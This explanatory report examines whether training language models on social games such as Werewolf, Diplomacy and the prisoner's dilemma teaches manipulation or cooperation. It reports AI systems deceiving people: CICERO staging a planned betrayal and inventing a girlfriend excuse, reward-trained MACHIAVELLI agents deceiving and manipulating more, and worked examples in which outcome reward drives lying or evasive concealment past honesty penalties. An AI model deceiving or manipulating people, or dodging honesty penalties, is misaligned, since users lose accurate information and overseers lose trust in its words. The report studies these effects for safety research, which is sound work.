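# Do social and competitive games teach language models manipulation or cooperation?

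## Social games, how models are trained on them, and what counts as manipulation

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This further training can include games of alliance, bluff and negotiation, such as Diplomacy, Werewolf, Avalon and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have models play these games, score them by the outcomes, and adjust them to score better. The other effects of this training are in dispute. A model that has improved at Werewolf may have become better at lying, catching liars or working with allies, or it may have improved only at Werewolf.

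Games appeal to developers as training material because the rules determine who won, so developers don't have to pay people or use another language model to grade conversations. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses games because model judges are expensive, noisy and open to exploitation. Opponents can also improve along with the model, which keeps the game hard. A small industry now supplies game-based training data, including the start-up Good Start Labs, which produces it for AI laboratories from Diplomacy and other games, according to *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), an announcement by Every, the start-up's incubator and investor.

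### What each game rewards

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for language models, groups them into five families by the social challenge each poses. *M3-BENCH* (2026) has four levels of rising complexity, from simple individual choices to language games with hidden roles. For studying manipulation, it is more useful to sort games by what they reward, and in particular by whether misleading the other players is required, advantageous or self-defeating.

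In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no agreement could leave both better off and neither has any reason to help the other. Kuhn poker is a small example, with two players, three cards, one card dealt to each player, and a single round of betting. Players mislead each other without speaking, by betting on a weak card. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Kuhn poker, noughts and crosses, and a simple negotiation game to improve mathematical and general reasoning rather than social skill.

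Hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, require some players to hide which side they are on. In the version of Werewolf that He and colleagues used, two werewolves, who know each other, face four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a particular player is a werewolf. Each day every survivor speaks once and the group votes to execute somebody. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving players. A werewolf who admits to being one has more or less lost, so werewolves have to lie, whereas the villagers have to pool what they know, test each other's claims and vote together. The same game can therefore train quite different habits depending on which role the model plays. Avalon has a similar structure, in which players who are secretly good or evil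 vote on who goes on missions, but an evil side that has lost the missions can still win by working out which good player is Merlin.

In bargaining games, players can lie but don't have to. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) includes a typical one, in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of item and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. A player can pretend to want an item, then "concede" it in return for one it does want, but two honest players can also reach a good division. Lying is also optional in Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances while competing to conquer a map of Europe and have only self-interest as a reason to keep their promises. Games like these are called mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

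A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains in the short run by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, with typical payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The game favours defection when played only once, but repeated play allows reciprocity because players can punish defection or reward cooperation in the next round.

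These categories overlap, as in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) built in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Two players divide coins over several rounds. Each privately holds a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the hands determine what the coins are worth to each player that round. The players exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If together they ask for more coins than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its demand.

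Suppose two players are splitting ten coins, and their hands make each coin worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. If both demand everything, each gets five coins and together they earn 55 points. If the player who values the coins less demands nothing, they earn 100, and because the hands change each round, both players earn more over many rounds. But demanding nothing requires trusting what the other player says about its hand. A player who lied successfully would earn 10 points instead of nothing, and the other player would lose 100. Both hands are revealed before the next round, so the victim can retaliate. Whether a model learns to lie or to be trustworthy here plausibly depends on how much weight its training gives to later rounds and on who it plays against.

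### One training step

Here, game training means changing a model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) using reward or examples from play. Learning from examples is the simpler method. He and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the turns that stronger models had played in 292 won games, mainly to teach the right format. Learning from reward follows a loop, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe for Avalon in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. The models play a game, the software records the dialogue, votes and result, and a training algorithm uses that record to update the models before they play again.

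Training usually updates the model by comparing games with one another. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was also used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the main set-up of He and colleagues, the model in training takes one seat, earlier versions of it fill the rest of its team, and a stronger model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, plays the other side. For each update, they draw 36 starting positions and play each one eight times with the same roles and seating, so that the luck of the deal doesn't affect the comparison. Each small update to the weights therefore requires 288 complete games.

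If the model wins three of its eight games from one of those starting positions, and a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the group average is 0.375. Each game $i$ then gets an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the game's score, $\bar{r}$ the group average and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation within the group. The three wins come out at about +1.3 and the five losses at about −0.8. The algorithm then makes everything the model wrote in the winning games somewhat more likely and everything it wrote in the losing games somewhat less likely, in proportion to those numbers. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the change. If all eight games end the same way, every advantage is zero and, apart from that penalty, the model learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for GRPO in general.

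A score of this kind is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and gives the algorithm no information about why a game was won. If a werewolf wins after framing an innocent villager, the false accusation gets the same credit as the sensible vote that followed it and any pointless remark in between. It takes many games for training to favour the moves that contribute to winning over those that don't. The reward doesn't distinguish honest moves from dishonest ones, so training favours deception only to the extent that it helps the model win.

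Researchers can instead reward something narrower than winning. Zhang and colleagues separate two skills that contribute to a win. Social reading is inferring other players' hidden roles, beliefs or next moves from what they say and do. Social influence is changing other players' votes or decisions by what one says. Researchers can reward a model for correctly naming the evil players or for changing a vote, regardless of which side wins. Social dilemmas need a different score because players receive payoffs every round. For these games, Piche and colleagues add up the payoffs that come after each move and compare the total with the average from other playthroughs of the same starting position.

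The choice of opponent also affects what a model learns. In self-play, a model trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both players, so the opponent improves whenever the model does. The two players receive opposite rewards, +1 and −1, and a separate running average of rewards is kept for each seat because some seats are easier to win from. A model that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones, so Piche and colleagues draw some opponents from a store of past copies. The alternative is a fixed opponent, as in the Werewolf set-up above, but the model may then learn little beyond that opponent's weaknesses.

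### Prompted to play, or trained on play

Most published studies of language models in social games don't train the models on the games. According to the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), researchers typically turn a game into written instructions and see what an existing model does with them. For the benchmark results in SocialGym, He and colleagues likewise ran ten models against each other across all the games without updating the models' weights.

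If a prompted model lies fluently as a werewolf, that shows what it had already learned from text and earlier training. It does not show that playing Werewolf made the model a better liar or that it will lie more in future. Prompted play provides a baseline, but measuring the effect of training requires testing the same model again afterward. Training can also have a much larger effect than prompting. When He and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B a strategy guide that GPT-5 had written for each game, its win rate on three hidden-role games rose from 33% to 42%. Imitation followed by reward training brought it to 81%.

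### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

Deception has the most settled definition of these three terms. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions of its own, and require only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and is explained by the system's goal in training. This definition is broad enough to cover a poker bluff and the feints of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which sent troops towards places it was not going to attack. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception similarly, with self-benefit as the aim. In what follows, deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in another for one's own ends. Studies disagree about whether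 keeping silent counts as deception, and a result can look quite different depending on whether the researchers counted concealment together with outright falsehood or separately.

Manipulation is harder. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition and proposed four dimensions along which definitions vary:

- incentive: whether influencing people raises the system's reward in training;
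- intent: whether the system can be understood as planning for that influence;
- covertness: how far the target is unaware of the attempt;
- harm: whether the target ends up worse off.

They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone might keep a friend off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focuses on the target's reasoning, which manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

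This report uses a similar definition, in which manipulation means steering another's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. Deception is one such means. The definition is imperfect. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) lists counterexamples to the idea that manipulation is what bypasses reason. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anything, and people often take each other's word for things without conscious reasoning, which nobody calls manipulation.

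The four dimensions give a mixed result for a player in the werewolf role. A reward for winning creates an incentive to mislead, but everyone in the game knows that somebody is lying, has agreed to play on those terms, and loses nothing except a game. The werewolf's lies are deception by any of the definitions above, but it is doubtful that they wrong anyone. The worry about game training is that a model will behave the same way towards a customer or a voter who has not agreed to such terms.

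Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. The acceptable part is rational persuasion, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) ties to relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Here, persuasion means changing beliefs or choices by communication, honest or not. It includes both a villager who talks the group into executing a real werewolf and a werewolf who talks the group into executing the Seer, and a count of changed votes would not distinguish between them.

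A capability is what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do unasked, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as a systematic tendency in its behaviour. In the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to members of the public about policy, money and health. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, which tests its capability. In another they gave it a hidden goal, did not ask for such tactics, and told it not to deceive. Manipulation in that condition is evidence of propensity, though imperfect evidence, since a hidden goal already pushes the model towards manipulation. Game training could raise either one without the other. A model might become expert at Werewolf and stay honest as an assistant, or it might gain no skill but become more willing to mislead.

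Researchers have given three answers to what these games teach. The first is that they teach manipulation. Park and colleagues argue that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win games with a social element. The second is that games can teach cooperation if the payoffs, opponents and training algorithm favour reciprocity, and Piche and colleagues set out to create those conditions. The third is that models carry little of either beyond the game, because they can raise their scores by memorising the conventions of a few games or the habits of one opponent.

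## The case that game training builds manipulation

The argument is that in many social games a player wins only if others believe something false, and training on the outcome strengthens whatever the model did in the games it won, including the lies that helped. The skills behind a good lie also aren't specific to one game. A werewolf has to work out what the other players already suspect, keep its story consistent with what it said two days earlier, and judge when to vote against its own partner. Someone running a scam needs much the same abilities.

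Training can produce a deceptive model even if the developer doesn't want one. *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, cites a negotiation system that Meta trained in 2017. It learned to bargain with false concessions, and its developers wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues more generally that deception can be useful to anyone trying to win or gain power, whether a politician or an AI system. The 2025 survey also called *AI Deception* makes the strongest claim, that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. This overstates the case, because whether training favours lying depends on the payoffs.

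### An accused werewolf

Suppose the group accuses a werewolf, which can either claim to be innocent or confess. If it claims innocence, the group spares it 40% of the time. If it confesses, the group always executes it. Survival scores 1 and execution scores 0. Before training, the model does each half of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.2$$

Lying earns 0.4 on average, which is 0.2 above the model's average reward of 0.2, and confessing earns 0, which is 0.2 below it. Training therefore makes lying more likely and confessing less likely. If the model lies with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.4p$, and lying beats that average by $0.4(1-p)$. This difference stays positive until $p = 1$, so training keeps favoring lying until the model never confesses.

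Training also favours some lies over others. At the start, a successful lie scores 0.8 above the average and a failed one 0.2 below it. Over many games, the model shifts towards the kinds of lie that this group believes. So the same reward can make a model both more willing to lie when accused and better at lying.

Developers could penalize the model for false statements. With a penalty of $c$, lying earns $0.4 - c$ on average and confessing still earns 0, so training discourages lying only if the penalty is above 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3, lying still earns 0.1 on average, and the model still drifts towards lying every time. The threshold also rises as the model improves. If the group comes to spare it 70% of the time, a penalty of 0.5 is no longer enough to discourage lying.

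Even a fine large enough to deter lying leaves the werewolf free to mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose the group spares it 25% of the time when it changes the subject. With a fine of 0.5, lying is worth −0.1, confessing 0 and changing the subject 0.25, so training favours evasion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, describes how most earlier work assumed one of two extremes, either that people can withhold information but cannot lie, or that they can lie without a direct penalty. A fine moves Werewolf from the second extreme towards the first, where concealment is still possible. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether withholding information counts as deception.

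Now suppose the accused player is a villager, who also claims to be innocent but is telling the truth. Say a bare denial saves it 40% of the time, and a denial that explains how it voted on earlier days saves it 60% of the time. If it starts by using each half the time, its average score is 0.5, so the explanation scores 0.1 above average and the bare denial 0.1 below. Training therefore reinforces the explanation, and the villager becomes more convincing without being rewarded for lying.

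Most players in Werewolf are villagers, so much of the training may look like this. That is only partly reassuring, because a model that trains in both roles can use the persuasive style it learned as a villager when it plays a werewolf. The reward directly favours convincing the other players, and it favours lying whenever telling the truth would lose the game.

### If the listeners learn too

The example assumes that the group keeps sparing 40% of accused players who claim innocence, however often those players turn out to be werewolves. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because listeners who also learn from experience should stop believing claims that anyone can freely make, true or not, which economists call cheap talk.

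The classic treatment is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Messages carry more information, in one sense, when the two sides want more similar things.

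*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) uses a small version of the game. The sender sees one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the sender wants the action to be higher by an amount $d$.

- With $d = 0.5$, the sender can report the exact number and the receiver can believe it.
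- With $d = 1.2$, exact reports break down. A sender who sees 3 would like an action of 4.2, so it would rather have the receiver think the number is 5. What survives is a vaguer message, "1 or 3" against "5, 7 or 9", because claiming the higher group would now overshoot.
- With $d = 2$, the sender can credibly distinguish only 1 from everything else.
- With $d = 4$, no message tells the receiver anything, and the receiver always chooses 5.

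An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk describes the two extremes. If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages are noise and the receiver ignores them.

By this reasoning, voters should learn to ignore claims of innocence, because guilty and innocent players all make them. The accused werewolf would still lie, because confessing would get it killed, but the lie wouldn't change anyone's mind. Training could then leave a model with a habit of making false statements and little skill at getting people to believe them.

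This objection is limited because it describes where learning ends up if both sides learn fully, and developers usually stop training long before that. In the meantime, the speaker may be practising how to find claims that a suspicious listener still accepts, which is the skill people worry about. The result also covers only claims that the speaker can make without staking anything. A poker bet loses money if it goes wrong, and bluffing persists even against opponents who expect it. According to Park and colleagues, Pluribus, a poker system from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed professional players into folding.

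How much training rewards manipulation depends on who the model trains against. Against a fixed opponent, like the one He and colleagues used in Werewolf, a lie that works once can keep working throughout training, whereas a self-play partner can learn to detect it.

People who use a trained model are more like the fixed opponent than the self-play partner, because they don't retrain between conversations. Cai and Wang's laboratory experiments give this reply some support. Receivers relied on messages even when their interests diverged so far from the senders' that the messages should have been worthless, and some believed whatever they were told. The researchers found no clear sign in a session of 31 rounds that people were learning to play as the theory predicts.

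In the same experiments, however, receivers trusted messages less when the sender's interests were further from their own. Senders were also more honest than the theory predicts, so some of the trust was deserved, and average payoffs were close to the equilibrium prediction. The danger is greater if a model has learned to exploit trust that human senders would partly have honoured. Participants in these experiments also knew about the conflict of interest, and the danger is greater still if a model's listeners don't.

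### CICERO

The debate began with a dispute over CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing agent that Meta presented in 2022. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its design differs from that of the language models researchers now train on games. Both sides still cite CICERO, but the details of its design affect what it can prove.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe CICERO's two main parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning module predicted what the other six players would do and chose CICERO's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit those moves. To train the language model, the researchers took nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games between people and labelled each with the moves that an honest speaker would most likely have been planning. They got these labels from a separate model trained only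 on situations where the players seemed to be telling the truth. The language model learned to write messages that matched the labels. During play, the planning module replaced the labels with CICERO's planned moves, so CICERO's messages should have described what it was going to do.

One filter then discarded messages that didn't fit CICERO's plan. Another discarded messages it estimated would hurt CICERO's prospects, since a fully honest agent might tell a neighbour which of the neighbour's territories was about to be attacked. Meta thus built CICERO to tell the truth about its plans, but to keep quiet when the truth would put it at a disadvantage.

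CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved this while constraining its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed. In their main example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because CICERO planned the betrayal before making the promise, so it can't simply have changed its mind.

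They also list plainer betrayals. In one, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that an agent can deceive people in a competitive game even though its developers tried to make it honest. They are much weaker evidence for the selection argument. Reward from self-play trained CICERO's planning module but not its language model. The copies didn't talk to each other during that training, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. So reward never made a misleading sentence more likely, whereas it does for the accused werewolf. The girlfriend story looks like an imitation of what human players type, and has nothing to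 do with planned moves.

The North Sea promise is harder to explain. CICERO's honesty system may not have fully covered it. The planning module supplied intended moves for the current turn only, and a model that imitated human play filled in later turns, so a promise about the future was not firmly tied to the plan. The filters also missed messages. In a small test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them.

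The filter that discarded messages likely to hurt CICERO's position comes closer to what critics fear, because it selected messages for CICERO's advantage, though only during play and without changing the model's weights. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies CICERO as deceptive on similar grounds. It judges systems by what they lead people to accept rather than by what their developers intended, and notes that Diplomacy penalises any player who discloses hostile plans.

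None of this shows how often CICERO deceived people, or how well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games that mixed CICERO with two to four people. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers took CICERO's plans from its internal record. A program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the final moves. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and successful persuasion when a player made a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the player's original plan.

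CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. In its messages to people, it broke commitments 0.76% of the time, whereas people broke them 1.2% of the time with CICERO and 1.5% of the time with each other. CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other. It seems to have won mainly by making better moves. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of CICERO, the most useful kind of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" (quoted in Lee, 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*).

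The broken-commitment figures are rough. When the researchers checked the program by hand, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It also couldn't detect false agreements to form an alliance or deceptions that developed over a long conversation. Park and colleagues' best example was a sham alliance, so both findings can be true. CICERO could occasionally stage an elaborate betrayal and still break specific promises less often than the people it played.

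Human players in the same games rarely caught each other's lies, even though they knew that lying was part of Diplomacy and marked every message they received as true or false. They sent each other 45 messages that they admitted were lies, and the recipients caught five. They also suspected CICERO of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments. Players who had already faced CICERO were better at recognising it, but this does not show that they were better at telling when it was lying.

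A tool can help listeners spot lies even if they don't become better judges themselves. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the part of CICERO that evaluates positions into a lie detector. For each proposal, the detector calculates how attractive it would look to the recipient if the proposer kept its word, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer didn't, and how much the proposer would gain from the trick. A classifier then uses these numbers and the text of the message to flag lies. In games between people, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. A model that plays well enough to see when a betrayal would benefit a player can therefore help the potential victim too.

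### MACHIAVELLI

CICERO is weak evidence that reward itself produces deception, but MACHIAVELLI is more direct. Alexander Pan and colleagues published this benchmark in 2023, so it too belongs to an earlier period. It has 134 text adventures in which a player reads a scene, picks an action from a menu and earns points for reaching goals. Labels mark which actions involve deception, manipulation, theft, killing and other harms, so researchers can train an agent purely to score points and count the harmful actions it takes.

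Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the exercise on ten of the games, training a separate agent for each. They compared each agent with one that acted at random, and set the random agent's level of each harm to 100. They also tested the "artificial conscience" from the original work. It is essentially the fine from the werewolf example, a penalty applied during training to any action that a classifier predicts to be harmful.

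| Agent | Deception | Manipulation | Points (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained on points alone | 142 | 167 | 29.7 |
| Trained on points, with the penalty | 98 | 105 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted but not trained on the games | 107 | 100 | 12.8 |

Training on points alone raised deception by about two-fifths and manipulation by two-thirds, though no one had asked the model to do either. By contrast, the prompted Llama 2 scored about as many points as the random agent and deceived or manipulated about as often.

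The increase is easy to overinterpret. The benchmark adds up harmful actions over a whole playthrough, so an agent that survives longer may accumulate more of them without becoming more ruthless. Every other harm that Mujtaba and colleagues measured also rose, which suggests a general indifference to harm rather than a specific tendency to deceive. In some scenes, deception may be the kinder choice. When the researchers steered agents away from certain harms, deception tended to move in the opposite direction to killing, probably because the menus often offer a lie as the alternative to violence.

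More importantly, these agents never had to make anyone believe them, because a human author had already written each lie and decided whether it would work. The agent only had to pick it from a list. MACHIAVELLI can show that reward makes an agent more inclined to choose deception, but not that it makes the agent better at deceiving a listener. Testing that requires models that write their own words, as in later experiments on steering votes in hidden-role games and on deceptive sales talk.

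The result with the penalty counts against the stronger versions of the argument. The penalised agent deceived and manipulated about as much as the random agent, but it kept nearly nine-tenths of the points that training had added. In these games, at least, most of what the agents learned about winning didn't depend on treating other characters badly.

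## The case that games can teach cooperation

Advocates of this view begin with the premise that people's interests are rarely completely opposed. A buyer and a seller, or two neighbouring countries, want some of the same things, so each can gain from an agreement and may also gain from breaking it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme on such situations in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They note that there are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the outcomes, and that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player, because two of the three can usually gain by working together against the other.

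AI researchers had nevertheless put much of their effort into chess, Go and two-player poker, which are zero-sum and so give a model no chance to learn to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues wanted training environments in which success depends on cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, argues that the need is growing. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says that AI systems are moving from conversing with one user to dealing with many people and other systems, whose interests only partly agree.

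In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) compares social skill with programming. Language models learned some programming by reading code, but they became far more reliable once developers trained them on tasks where a computer could check the result. Agarwal, who writes for Softmax, a research lab that runs multiplayer games for AI agents, expects models to need similar practice at bargaining, making credible commitments and repairing trust. In games, a model can break a promise, suffer retaliation and win back its partner thousands of times without anyone losing money. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*, which promotes the lab's games, goes further and claims, without offering evidence, that the skills agents earn there "carry into the real world".

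The choice of game matters because some mixed-motive games eventually reward betrayal. In Diplomacy, each player ultimately wants to win alone, so alliances break down, as Wongkamjan and colleagues point out in their study of CICERO. A game can teach players to keep agreements only if it continues to reward them for doing so.

### When cooperation pays

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game that can do this. Each round has the same payoffs as before: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. A partner playing a strategy called grim trigger cooperates until you defect once, then defects forever. The weight you put on the next round compared with this one is $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. It can represent your patience or the chance that there will be a next round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde,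 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to sustain cooperation between language models, and uses a biased coin toss after each round to decide whether play continues.

If you always cooperate, you get 3 points every round, worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. If you defect, you get 5 points now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

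A defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. If each round counts only 0.3 times as much, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4.

This result requires repetition, and the players must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, both defect in that round because no one can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in round nine then brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation breaks down completely only if each player knows that the other knows the length, and so on through as many layers as there are rounds. Even so, a developer who always trains on ten-round games gives the model a reason to defect near the end.

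The players also need memory, which for a language model usually means having the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. And the partner has to respond to what the player does. Defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3 against a partner who always cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who always defects, so it scores higher than cooperating against either of them, however much weight the player puts on the future.

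Grim trigger is a strong deterrent, but it never forgives a mistake. If each player slips once in a hundred moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both players earn 1 point a round from then on. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving. It did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Dafoe and colleagues list four strengths: it starts by cooperating, punishes defection, resumes cooperating after the partner does, and is easy for other players to understand.

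Forgiveness weakens the deterrent, however. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment, and return to cooperating. That earns 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from cooperating throughout, so cooperation now requires a weight of at least two-thirds on the next round. How much to forgive depends on how often partners make mistakes and how often they cheat, and a model could plausibly learn this from practice.

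### Where learning starts

A model may fail to learn cooperation even when cooperation would pay, because mutual defection is also stable. If your partner always defects, you do best by defecting too. Take a weight of 0.6 and a model that must choose between grim trigger and constant defection. Its total score depends on its partner:

| The model's strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
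|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Grim trigger does better only if more than half of the model's partners also use it. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold drops to one partner in 17. So what a model learns can depend on how its partners behave when training begins.

Small neural networks that learn from scratch act more or less at random at first, so neither player responds to what the other does. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Training therefore rewards defection before either player has learned to reciprocate. Dafoe and colleagues make the related point that players can sustain cooperation because they have seen it work, but to reach it they must first "jointly imagine or stumble towards" it.

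Language models may be able to imagine cooperation because they have read about tit-for-tat, and about many promises, feuds and reconciliations. Researchers have accordingly moved from agents that start with no prior knowledge to agents built on language models, as *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes. Agarwal calls the habits that models pick up from human text "cached social policies", such as protecting the vulnerable and not abandoning people who trusted you. Earlier language models seem to have had such habits. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which these models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and retaliated less.

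That is less helpful for training than it sounds, because a partner that forgives everything is the unresponsive cooperator described above, and a model trained against it learns to exploit it. Training needs partners that reciprocate from the start, which kindness alone doesn't ensure.

Newer models also seem less cooperative by default. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, and all consistently defected when the game was played once, with or without explicit reasoning. Agarwal describes a similar pattern in models' answers to a popular internet poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone lives; otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red, which keeps the chooser alive whatever others do. Agarwal attributes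 this to training on mathematics and code, but acknowledges that small changes in wording alter the answers.

Defecting gives a player the higher payoff in a single round, so it reveals little about what a model would do in a longer relationship. Models cooperated more when Tewolde and colleagues gave them reasons to. Contracts with payments between players worked best, along with trusted mediators who could choose moves on the players' behalf. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, which suggests that they understood when cooperation would benefit them. Repeated play also produced cooperation, but much less when partners varied. This is a concern for training on games, because a deployed model will deal with many different partners.

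Developers could also change the setting in which models meet rather than the models themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues for studying contracts, mediators and similar arrangements because the people who design a marketplace for AI agents may not control what those agents want. Some researchers in the field also doubt the standard exercises. The foundation's essay on agent properties, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, proposes finding out which properties of agents cause good or bad outcomes when several agents interact, then testing for them.

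### Practice at catching liars

Hidden-role games need a separate defence because some players have to lie. In the version of Werewolf described earlier, two players practise lying while four practise catching them. Training on the game could therefore make a model better at reading other players, and a model that spots lies could protect its users. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* makes a similar case for using Werewolf as a test, since the game shows both how well a model detects manipulation and how well it manipulates. Experiments are needed to establish whether training improves detection.

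Better detection would also support cooperation. The calculation for grim trigger assumed that the partner notices every defection. Suppose instead that the partner notices each defection with probability $d$, and that the weight on the next round is 0.9. A player who defects until caught earns 5 points a round, then 1 point a round. On average, this earns more than cooperating if $d$ is below 1/9. If training raised the partner's chance of noticing from 5% to 20%, cheating would earn less than cooperating.

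Simulations in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) offer some support. The paper's agent infers what other agents want and believe, then cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in a wider range of games with this agent, which also outcompeted simpler agents that couldn't make these inferences. The agent wasn't a language model, but the result shows how understanding what others want and believe can make selective trust worthwhile.

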